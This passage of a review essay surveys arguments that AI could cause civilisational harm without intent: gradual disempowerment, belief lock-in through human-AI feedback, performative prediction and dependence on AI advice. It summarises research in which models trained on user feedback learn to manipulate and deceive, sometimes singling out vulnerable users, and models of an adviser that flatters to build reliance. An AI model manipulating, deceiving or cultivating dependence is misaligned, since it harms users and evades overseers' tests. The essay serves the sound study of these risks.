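The scenario's trigger is also too large to illustrate the hypothesis that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is weak. Losing power across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario does not show how much difference the earlier harms made.

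Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected. COVID-19 showed this when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But the example also supports the objection, because vaccines spread around the world too and most economies recovered.

### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

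In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the danger that humans will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. This gradual disempowerment could happen without a collapse.

Institutions serve people partly because people put pressure on them by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions cannot work without human labour, thought and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, institutions have less need to keep people healthy, educated and content. Deliberate pressure also weakens, since a strike doesn't threaten an employer who can replace the strikers with AI.

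Wages have made up about 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies make things like coffee because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. As AI improves, companies that keep close human supervision may lose out to those that do not. People also have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves employers more dependent on AI.

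At first, people may grow richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose people account for 70 of every 100 dollars spent and AI-run businesses for the other 30. If people's spending doubles to 140 while AI-run spending grows to 1,260, people are twice as rich but their share has fallen to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. It becomes *absolute* if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

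Owning shares in AI companies might protect some people, but perhaps not for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The argument about culture is that AI systems that write, recommend and pass on material could remove a limit on the harm an ideology can do. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues offer an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. People shared the conversations online, the text entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney became famous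 because people found it fascinating, so the case does not show that a culture can survive without people.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI companies to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. A strike by half of all workers puts 45% of a government's revenue at risk if workers provide 90% of it, but only 5% if AI companies provide 90% and workers the rest. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas automated forces might not, and better surveillance could stop a protest before it begins.

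The oil comparison supports only a tendency. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive as a government comes to depend less on its citizens for money, at least while people still staff the courts, the ministries and the army.

Gradual disempowerment comes closer than the production web to describing a catastrophe without rogue machines. Each AI might do what its user asked, and people and organisations responding to ordinary incentives could drive the whole process. But the AI systems in this account run companies, manage investments and carry out government policy with little supervision. The argument therefore assumes autonomy, but not harmful intent or self-preservation drives. An AI that only answered questions could not replace soldiers, but it could contribute to the process if officials and managers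 stopped thinking for themselves.

So far, the argument rests on history and economic reasoning rather than measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If these figures rose for years while people kept as much influence over companies and governments as before, the argument would look much weaker.

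### Whether "without intent" excuses anyone

The computer scientist David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, had earlier criticized the vocabulary of this debate in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). Krueger agrees that most existential risk from AI is structural, since hardly anyone wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk to it for a large personal benefit. Krueger objects to calling the result an accident, writing in a comment below the post that "a known side-effect is not an accident." The word, Krueger argues, suggests that nobody could have foreseen the result and so excuses the people responsible.

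Several researchers replied that calling something an "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally crashes into an IKEA. Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents suggests the solution is for developers to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

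Legal categories are more useful here than either word. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five, which could apply to a company that releases a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice:

- intent, if the company wants users to come to harm;
- oblique intent, if it wants only profit but knows that harm will follow;
- recklessness, if it knows that harm may follow and goes ahead;
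- negligence, if it does not know but should;
- accident, if nobody could have expected it to know.

A harm that nobody intended could fall into any of the last four categories, and only the last is innocent. Krueger's "known side-effect" is worse than negligence, because the company knew about it. So calling a harm unintended does not settle who is to blame for it.

Blame is harder to assign when millions of people each contribute a little, as they do to climate change. A manager who replaces one department with AI does little by that alone to disempower humanity. Even where blame is fair, punishing one company may not reduce the danger if a competitor takes its place. So a government might reasonably fine a reckless company and also pass a rule that binds all its competitors.

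### Why people could not take their influence back

In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that these scenarios tend not to establish that the loss of human influence would be permanent. People may hand important decisions to AI and lose influence as a result, but they might keep the legal right to decide, have other systems to switch to, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. Even a long failure to recover would not prove that recovery was impossible. Similarly, Kasirzadeh describes a terrible collapse but explains less about why the survivors could never rebuild.

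The analysis distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently. A patient under anaesthetic has no influence over the operation but will almost certainly wake up. A society could have plenty of influence today and still be likely to lose it permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues had already partly answered this by arguing that attempts to repair one institution can put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can again buy what they need, but the state that now supports them no longer depends on them. If the state also protects them from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would restrain the state, but would also make it more responsive to whatever that culture had persuaded them to want. Companies that profit from automation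 can also lobby against limits on it, as tobacco companies did against limits on smoking, and a country that limits automation may fall behind its rivals.

The short workshop paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds that people may lose the skills needed to take back control. In its account, governments keep moving their experts from prevention to the latest emergency, the experts leave, and once expertise falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs too much. In Sahoo's simulation, governments reach that threshold in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with countermeasures such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. The model assumes that a threshold exists, so its results cannot show that there is one. People could also be kept from trying to regain control by lock-in, in which a belief or value has become so dominant that new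 evidence no longer shifts it.

These arguments give good reasons to expect a slow and expensive recovery, which is enough to establish a civilisational risk but not an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can still intervene.

Automated police and armies are probably the most plausible cause of a permanent loss of power, because people with no other power have sometimes regained it through revolt or because soldiers refused to stop them. But if a ruler commands those forces, someone is in charge, and the danger is much like the one in the misuse model. If the forces pursue aims of their own, it is the danger that Carlsmith describes. The loss could be permanent with no one in charge only if machines kept enforcing rules that nobody had chosen to make permanent but that nobody could any longer change in practice.

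## How widespread AI advice could entrench errors and dependence

Automated armies and companies run by machines are a long way from how most people use AI, which is to ask it questions. A narrower argument for civilisational risk needs only that everyday use. It concerns *informational influence*, the effect of an AI's answers, rankings or advice on what people believe and do, and it has four premises:

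1. Very large numbers of people get answers from AI.
2. Many of those answers come from the same few systems, or from systems that make the same mistakes.
3. People act on the answers, often without checking them.
4. What people then believe and do feeds back into the AI, or into their own habits, in ways that make mistakes harder to correct.

If all four are true, a mistake can spread through a society and stay there, even though the AI has only answered questions. The damage depends on the subject of the mistake, since a false belief about how a disease spreads may do harm that one about who invented the zip would not.

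### Reach, shared mistakes and delegation

The easiest premise to establish is that AI advice reaches many people. CTV News reports that OpenAI has passed one billion active users. OpenAI lists practical guidance among the leading uses of ChatGPT, along with writing and looking for information.

Sharing a source of advice changes the effect of mistakes even if it doesn't make them more common. Suppose a thousand people ask the same question of a thousand unrelated advisers, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. About 20 people get a bad answer, and the other 980 can correct them. If all thousand ask a single adviser with the same error rate, there is a 98% chance that nobody gets a bad answer and a 2% chance that everybody does. In that case, comparing answers makes the mistake look correct because everyone has the same one.

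Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call this a monoculture of advice. They borrow the idea from research on *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Society can end up worse off as a result, even when the algorithm makes each decision-maker more accurate. They think that whether AI advice has this effect depends on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how far each model adapts to its user, and how differently people phrase their questions.

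The premise that people act on the answers is less well supported. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define *AI delegation* as using an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less independent thought. Stopping a drug because of what a chatbot said about its side effects may count as delegation, but merely asking about them does not. They concede that evidence of such delegation is limited, because most studies record what people intend to do or say they do. They also point out that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional.

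Feedback is the most contested premise and the most important, since without it a mistake would last only until somebody noticed. One possible feedback loop runs through training data. Engineers know that models get worse when they learn from text that earlier models wrote, and they can try to filter such text out. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry instead about a loop that passes through people. If someone gets an opinion from a chatbot and writes it in their own words, no filter for machine-written text will catch it.

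### How training can reward changing the user

A company that trains software to serve its users may also, without meaning to, reward the software for changing them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a news service that scores its software on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The software can raise its score by predicting readers better or by making them easier to predict. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Such a change can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it forecasts.

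Krueger and colleagues tested whether software would improve its prediction scores by making the data easier to predict. In one test, it predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them made the other vary less in the next round, and so easier to predict. A standard learning algorithm did not exploit this. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many copies of the software and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With a large population, the software often settled on the wrong forecast, because copies that happened to make later rounds easier scored better and were kept, without any copy needing to look ahead.

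The same thing happened in a toy news service, where showing readers a story raised their interest in similar stories, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. The outer loop made the software more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues saw this extra change only in software more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker software cannot find the shortcut. They tried to prevent it by repeatedly moving each copy to a different group of readers, so that it could not benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

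The experiment by Krueger and colleagues shows that the way a company selects its software can bring out an incentive that would otherwise not affect the software's behavior. A company that tries out many versions of a chatbot and keeps the ones users like best is running a loose equivalent of the experiment's outer loop. The experiment does not show how changeable real readers are, because Krueger and colleagues built their readers to be changeable.

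*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example is a biased coin, but the same reasoning applies to borrowers. Suppose a group of borrowers has a 70% chance of repaying if the bank forecasts 50%, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the real chance by 2 points because it gets them a cheaper loan. If the bank forecasts 70%, 74% will repay. After retraining its software on the new data, the bank forecasts 74% and sees 74.8% repay. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 75%, which matches the actual repayment rate. The researchers call such a forecast *performatively stable*.

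A less accurate forecast would score better on squared error, the usual measure. If the bank forecasts 83%, about 77% of the borrowers repay, so the forecast is nearly 7 points too high. But the borrowers have become more predictable, which improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it. In general, if *g* is the gap between 50% and the chance of repayment without any influence, and *k* is the strength of the influence (both 0.2 here), the stable forecast is 50% plus *g*/(1 − *k*) and the best-scoring one is 50% plus *g*/(1 − 2*k*).

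Ordinary retraining leads to the stable forecast without anticipating how forecasts will affect people. Only scoring the software on the consequences of its own forecasts would push it to 83%. Retraining can also fail to settle if a small change in the forecast has a large effect on people. The stable forecast has a subtler problem. It is correct about a situation it helped to create, so an auditor who compares it with what borrowers did will find nothing wrong.

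Language models can learn to exploit the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, which made the problem harder to detect.

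It is also hard to say what developers should aim for instead if an AI can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight natural definitions of alignment for this situation. Each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

### How a group can count the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way a whole population could become stuck on a false belief without any software having learned to influence people. In the paper's model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the risk of a medicine's side effect. Every round, each of them makes a new measurement with some random error.

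Each agent has a *private* belief, which is the average of its own measurements, and an *aggregate* belief, which also includes what it has heard from others. Agents share only the aggregate belief. Every belief has a *precision*, which measures confidence. When agents combine beliefs, they give more weight to the more precise ones, after multiplying the precision of each other agent's belief by how much they trust that agent.

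The *trust matrix* W lists these trust weights. The AI gives each person a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI a weight of λ₂. People do not talk to one another in this version. For an AI and three people, it looks like this:

| | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust given by the AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Trust given by person 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust given by person 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
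| Trust given by person 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 0 means ignoring someone, and a weight of 1 means taking their stated confidence at face value. Confidence then follows a simple rule:

q(next round) = p(next round) + W × q(this round)

Here p is the list of everyone's private precision and q is the list of everyone's aggregate precision.

People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the AI. For example, a man might tell the AI that he thinks a medicine is risky. When the AI later tells him that the medicine seems risky, he becomes more confident, even though the answer partly reflects his own opinion. His greater confidence then influences the AI's later answers.

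Suppose 100 people each have one unit of confidence, and the AI's trust in each person and each person's trust in the AI both have a weight of 0.11. The AI collects 100 × 0.11 = 11 units, and each person takes 0.11 × 11 = 1.21 units back from it. On the first trip, most of this is new information from the other 99 people. But the same evidence keeps circulating, and each trip multiplies its weight by 1.21, so after ten trips it counts for 6.7 times as much as it should. If both trust weights are 0.1, each unit comes back as exactly 1 and the evidence does not gain weight.

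The multiplier is (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂, and Qiu and colleagues prove that it decides the outcome. If it is 1 or less, everyone's aggregate belief is certain to approach the truth in the long run. If it is more than 1, the probability that the aggregate beliefs approach the truth is zero. With 101 agents, weights of 0.1 give exactly 1, which is still safe, while weights of 0.11 give 1.21, which is not. (The theorem as printed has the symbol for the private belief, but the proof is about the aggregate one. Private beliefs approach the truth in any case, because they are averages of independent measurements.)

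They also ran the equations on a computer. With a multiplier of 0.9, the group found the truth. With 1.0, it still headed towards the truth but was overconfident. With 1.1, it settled on a wrong number in all 15 runs. New measurements arrive at a steady rate while confidence in the old ones grows exponentially, so the earliest measurements determine what everybody believes.

### What the lock-in model assumes

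The theorem shows that the group will be wrong, but not by how much. Working through the equations for 100 people and a multiplier of 1.21 gives a typical lasting error of only about 2% or 3% of the error in one person's single measurement, because the group's independent mistakes mostly cancel out before the belief locks in. Lock-in is far more dangerous if everyone starts with the same mistake, which the model does not include. It is also more dangerous if the truth changes later. For example, if the manufacturer altered the medicine after the group had made up its mind, people would keep measuring the new risk, but their measurements would hardly change what they believed.

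The size of the group can also be misleading. With a billion users, trust weights of 0.00004 would be enough to pass the threshold, but Qiu and colleagues note that people give less weight to each member of a larger group, and that a poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's confidence more than their own, regardless of the number of users.

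Trust also changes with experience. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that varies between people and over time. The extension holds only if trust changes slowly and the multiplier stays above 1. A sharp loss of trust after visible failures would break the loop.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants in its experiments trusted AI from the start, even if they had never used it, and trusted it less only after learning that it had been wrong. In final rounds without such feedback, the AI reversed 89% of the beliefs that people held with low confidence and 44% of those they held with high confidence. Among participants who were told that the AI had argued for a falsehood four times in a row, reliance fell close to chance only for those already very confident in their own answer. It is therefore reasonable to assume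 that trust stays high on questions where nobody finds out the right answer, such as whether a career change was wise, but not on questions where people do find out, such as how to get to the station.

Training may also reduce double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes language models trained to discount reports that only repeat earlier evidence. When simulated users repeated an AI's conclusions back to it without adding anything new, this training cut drift and error by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure. Real users rarely reveal where an opinion came from, but the result suggests that developers could lower the multiplier without asking people to be less trusting.

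Qiu and colleagues argue that giving everyone a personal AI, instead of a common source of advice, would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related "trust trap". Users come to trust an assistant that closely matches their values and consult it more, and its advice then holds them to the preferences it learned in the past. With personal AIs, errors would at least differ from person to person, so people could still correct one another if they talked.

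### Looking for lock-in in simulations and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations with language models. A hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated people with opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, including whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. Another copy simulated an authority that could see the others' opinions. On all four questions, opinions moved close to one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In the Ginsburg run, opinions were divided at first, with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds almost all were around 0.9.

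The instructions may have contributed to this by telling the simulated people that the authority had expertise and requiring them to take an unambiguous stance in under ten words. The simulated people received no new evidence during the runs. The questions have no agreed answer, so the runs show that opinions converged, but not that they converged on something false.

The test on real conversations used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations collected over a year from 167,062 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, is 0 if all the concepts in a set of messages are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

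They predicted that users' messages would become less diverse over time, and that this decline would speed up whenever a new version of GPT, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one.

Over time, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. Across concepts of all kinds, diversity fell in messages to both models.

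The prediction about new versions had more support. The trend on the main measure turned downward at all three version changes in the data. For the last GPT-3.5 update, however, some other measures showed no clear effect, and one leaned the opposite way. When Qiu and colleagues looked at the most active 1% of users and adjusted for factors such as language and conversation length, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

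Among light users, diversity went up with use. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people who found the chatbot unhelpful stopped using it, and that newcomers kept finding new uses for it.

They call their findings early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version can also have different abilities from the old one, which might attract different questions. OpenAI may not have trained on these particular conversations, so the test assumes that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. Messages also show what people ask about rather than what they believe, so someone who asks ChatGPT only about immigration could hold any view on it and change that view often.

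### An adviser that gains from being relied on

Dependence can grow in a single relationship between a person and an AI, whatever the rest of society does. Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only talk, like the question-answering oracles that Bostrom and others have studied. Oberman argues that anyone can ignore such an AI in a single exchange but may lose that ability over a long relationship. People tend to think such an AI is safe because they assume they can always ignore it. For example, a driver asks for directions, finds that they are usually right, stops checking them, and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

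The model follows the person's *reliance*, written ε, which is the share of their behaviour that follows the advice. It changes every round:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

The growth rate η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and the decay rate δ is how fast reliance fades. Reliance grows more slowly as ε approaches 1, because it has less room to increase.

Suppose that the growth rate η is 0.1, the decay rate δ is 0.05 and the person starts with no reliance. Reliance is 0.1 after one round, 0.185 after two and about 0.54 after ten. It settles at two thirds, where growth each round (0.1 × 1/3) equals decay (0.05 × 2/3). If the AI then stopped building reliance, reliance would take about 14 rounds to fall by half.

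An AI trained to win approval may have an incentive to keep building people's reliance on it. In Oberman's model, people's approval of a message depends on how good it is, plus a bonus that grows with reliance, because people who already defer to an adviser question it less. Each round, the AI can *answer*, which earns the most approval now but does not build reliance, or *cultivate*, which means sending a message that is more engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. Cultivating earns less approval now but more later, because it builds reliance.

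Whether cultivating reliance is worthwhile for the AI depends on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's example, a cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1 and raises reliance from zero to 1%, which then adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The AI values approval in each round at 95% of its value in the round before. In a fifteen-round session, a cultivating message at the start adds a discounted total of 0.097 over the remaining fourteen rounds, slightly less than the 0.1 lost, so the best strategy is never to cultivate. In a sixteen-round session, the message adds 0.102, so the best strategy includes cultivating.

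The AI's incentive to cultivate reliance changes suddenly, but the harm does not. In a sixteen-round session, the AI benefits from cultivating reliance only in the first round, so reliance rises to just 1%. If the relationship had no end and reliance did not fade, the same AI would cultivate it for 64 rounds, until the person followed about 47% of its advice. It would then stop, because continuing would lose more than it gained.

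For a relationship with no fixed end, cultivating pays if the discount factor (0.95 in the example) is greater than

c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

where c is the immediate cost in approval and α is the bonus for complete reliance. The example's threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. An AI with exactly the same reward can therefore be harmless in short sessions and build dependence in long ones, and a test that covers only short sessions will miss the difference.

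### What caps and memory resets protect

Checking an AI once, before launch, gives no protection in this model. Suppose a regulator requires that no message shift a person's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance. Reliance is defined as the most that a message can shift behaviour, so every message passes even as reliance goes up.

An outside rule that kept people from following AI advice in more than 10% of cases would limit how much control they could lose from then on. But it would not undo earlier harm, and below the cap the AI would still gain by cultivating people's reliance on it. The rule also would not prevent irreversible mistakes. If an AI advises a farmer every day to sell his land, and he has a 10% chance of following the advice each time, there is a 90% chance that he will have sold within 22 days.

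Oberman's general guarantee for caps is also loose. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 10% cap limits the loss to 40 units, but the most anyone could lose is 20. The guaranteed limit falls below that maximum only if the cap is below 5%. It is also unclear who would measure how much of a person's behaviour follows advice, or who would enforce a cap. Oberman adds that the guarantee covers one relationship at a time, and that any institution enforcing a cap would consist of people who use AI themselves.

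Memory resets work by removing the incentive to cultivate reliance. In the example, if a reset comes every fifteen rounds, cultivating reliance never produces a net gain. But the example assumes that a reset returns the person's reliance to zero, whereas a real user still remembers earlier conversations. Someone who has trusted ChatGPT for three years will not become wary just because the chat history has disappeared. Oberman accepts that resets do not limit influence within a session if the person begins it with high trust or quickly builds a rapport. Like caps, resets do not undo harm that has already happened.

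After withdrawing its flattering update in 2025, OpenAI reported that user memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. But memory also makes a chatbot more useful, because people don't have to explain their illness or job again every time. Caps have a similar drawback, because they limit good advice as well as bad.

### How realistic the patient adviser is

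Long relationships matter in Oberman's model only because it assumes that cultivating lowers approval at first. If flattery instead raises approval immediately, even an AI that gives no weight to future approval will flatter, and short sessions will not stop it. This second case fits the 2025 update better, since OpenAI blamed that update's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback.

*Position* (2026), which calls for designing language models around users' well-being, similarly argues that training across the industry generally favours whatever feels most supportive in the moment, often agreement, even when this makes people worse off later. If that is right, most chatbots are too geared to the short term to act as Oberman's patient adviser, but they can still make users dependent.

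Companies do train other software for longer-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that recommends Pinterest posts with the aim of making users more likely to return and stay active. A company could train a chatbot in a similar way, although returning to a website is different from following advice.

OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore help or hurt. Users who regret bad advice would count against the model. But a longer horizon would also reward the model for cultivating reliance, if people who have come to depend on an AI give it better ratings. Oberman assumes that they do. Without those better ratings, cultivating reliance would bring the model no reward, so whether reliance raises ratings is one of the first things researchers should measure.

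Oberman's model also leaves out a common and sensible way to use advice. A driver who hears "turn left" may guess that there is a traffic jam ahead and choose a third route, neither obeying the advice nor ignoring it. The more often people respond this way, the less well the model describes them.

### Whether the argument needs an agent

Oberman accepts that the patient adviser has a goal, writing that "anything optimized for approval has one". The paper also compares building reliance to the way a power-seeking agent acquires resources. An AI that gives up approval now to gain influence later is choosing its answers because they promote its objective, which is Carlsmith's test for agentic planning. It may not meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, because it may not understand what power over people would bring. But it has too much agency to be an example of harm from a system without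 goals.

The experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest an intermediate case. None of their copies planned ahead, but selection among them produced much the same behaviour as planning would have. A company that selected whichever version of its chatbot retained users longest could end up with one that encourages dependence, even though neither the chatbot nor anyone at the company had planned it. Whether this counts as agency is partly a matter of definition. In practice, an inspector who searched the chatbot for a plan might find none, and would learn more by asking how the company chose that version.

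Most of the argument from informational influence applies even to an AI whose training does not reward influence. Such an AI can still give a billion people the same wrong answer and have them act on it. Feedback can also weaken correction without such training. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, the AI only collects opinions and repeats them, and in the lending example, the bank only retrains on what its borrowers did. People also lose skills they do not use, even if nothing encourages them to stop. Oberman points out that this loss requires no incentive on the AI's part, and that neither caps nor resets would bring the skills back.

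These processes are also easier to stop than an adviser that benefits from dependence, because nothing in them resists correction. Developers can train an AI to give less weight to claims that merely repeat one another, a bank can offer some borrowers a standard rate to see how they do when its forecast doesn't affect their terms, and a hospital can have its doctors practise diagnosis without AI. But somebody has to see the need first. The usual signs of trouble may be missing, since the forecasts match the outcomes and the people who could object have all heard the same answer.

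## The view that societies notice harm and correct it

Many researchers who doubt that AI could ruin a civilisation without anyone's intent expect people to see trouble coming and act on it. They can point out that outside researchers found the bias in the hospital software, and that within days OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. If societies usually respond like this, small harms will not add up to a collapse, because people will repair most of the damage before more occurs.

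### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually and under human control. Researchers invent an AI method, developers build products with it, and people then change how they work. Society feels the main effects only in the last of these stages, which is also the slowest. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

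Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess at a superhuman level in a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because companies could not safely put many more cars on the road at each round.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control without approving every decision an AI makes. Auditors can examine a system before and during use, staff can monitor it for odd behaviour, and automatic cut-offs can stop it at a preset limit. They expect more and more jobs to consist of such supervision, mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. In self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo leads the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

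But customers punish only the mistakes they notice. Car crashes are obvious, but hospitals kept using software that underestimated Black patients' needs, and ChatGPT's users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem with social media, where it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm, competition pushed companies to use recommendations more heavily, and regulators were slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. Chatbot advice looks much more like social media.

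The argument from slow adoption is also weaker when no organisation has to change, as when someone asks a chatbot about a medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of US adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. They caution that computers cost far more and that these figures ignore how much people use each technology. This is a fair point about reach, but it leaves open how quickly people come to rely on AI for serious decisions.

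Narayanan and Kapoor consider the slower harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They write that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, concentrated power, declining trust and a weaker free press matter far more than a machine takeover. They therefore disagree with Kasirzadeh mostly about whether society could recover, and much of what they fear would count as civilisational risk. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so a disaster like the one in Minab does not test it.

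### Resilience as a defence

They favour *resilience* as the remedy, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Measures to build it include early-warning systems, a duty to report harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, support for the press and competition between AI companies. Competition would also make it less likely that everybody gets the same wrong answer, provided rival models do not make the same mistakes.

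The main alternative is to restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue that this depends on a single chokepoint, which fails as soon as somebody finds a cheaper way to train a model. They prefer the approach taken in computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, companies paid outsiders to report software flaws, tested software automatically and got better at fixing it, and governments did not ban people from using the internet.

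That transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have done little to build resilience against AI. Building resilience requires legislators, agencies and many other organisations to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. They therefore give a reason to think that societies can correct the harm from AI, but also evidence that the United States has not prepared to do so.

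### What changed in the 2026 restatement

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation. They now say explicitly that they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available. They also take seriously the possibility of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates AI research, and want to measure progress towards it. However, they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

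This is less of a retreat than it may seem. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor already called technical progress rapid and held that their argument would survive any speed-up in AI methods, though they also discussed at length what might slow those methods down, such as limited hardware and researchers crowding around the same ideas. The tone about institutions has changed more. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI would not need "drastic policy interventions", whereas the new piece opens with the claim that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, because the first was largely about restrictions on AI itself, but the second is much less reassuring.

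In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan still argued that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society, and he expected the effects to take decades. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual impact does not show that AI is like earlier technologies. That seems right. Slow change gives people time to respond, but they may not use it, and gradual disempowerment is slow by definition.

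### The reactions that gradual scenarios leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes harm worse, whereas in real societies growing harm also provokes people to reduce it. The charge is overstated, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss several countermeasures before explaining why they might fail. But neither account includes much about organised opposition.

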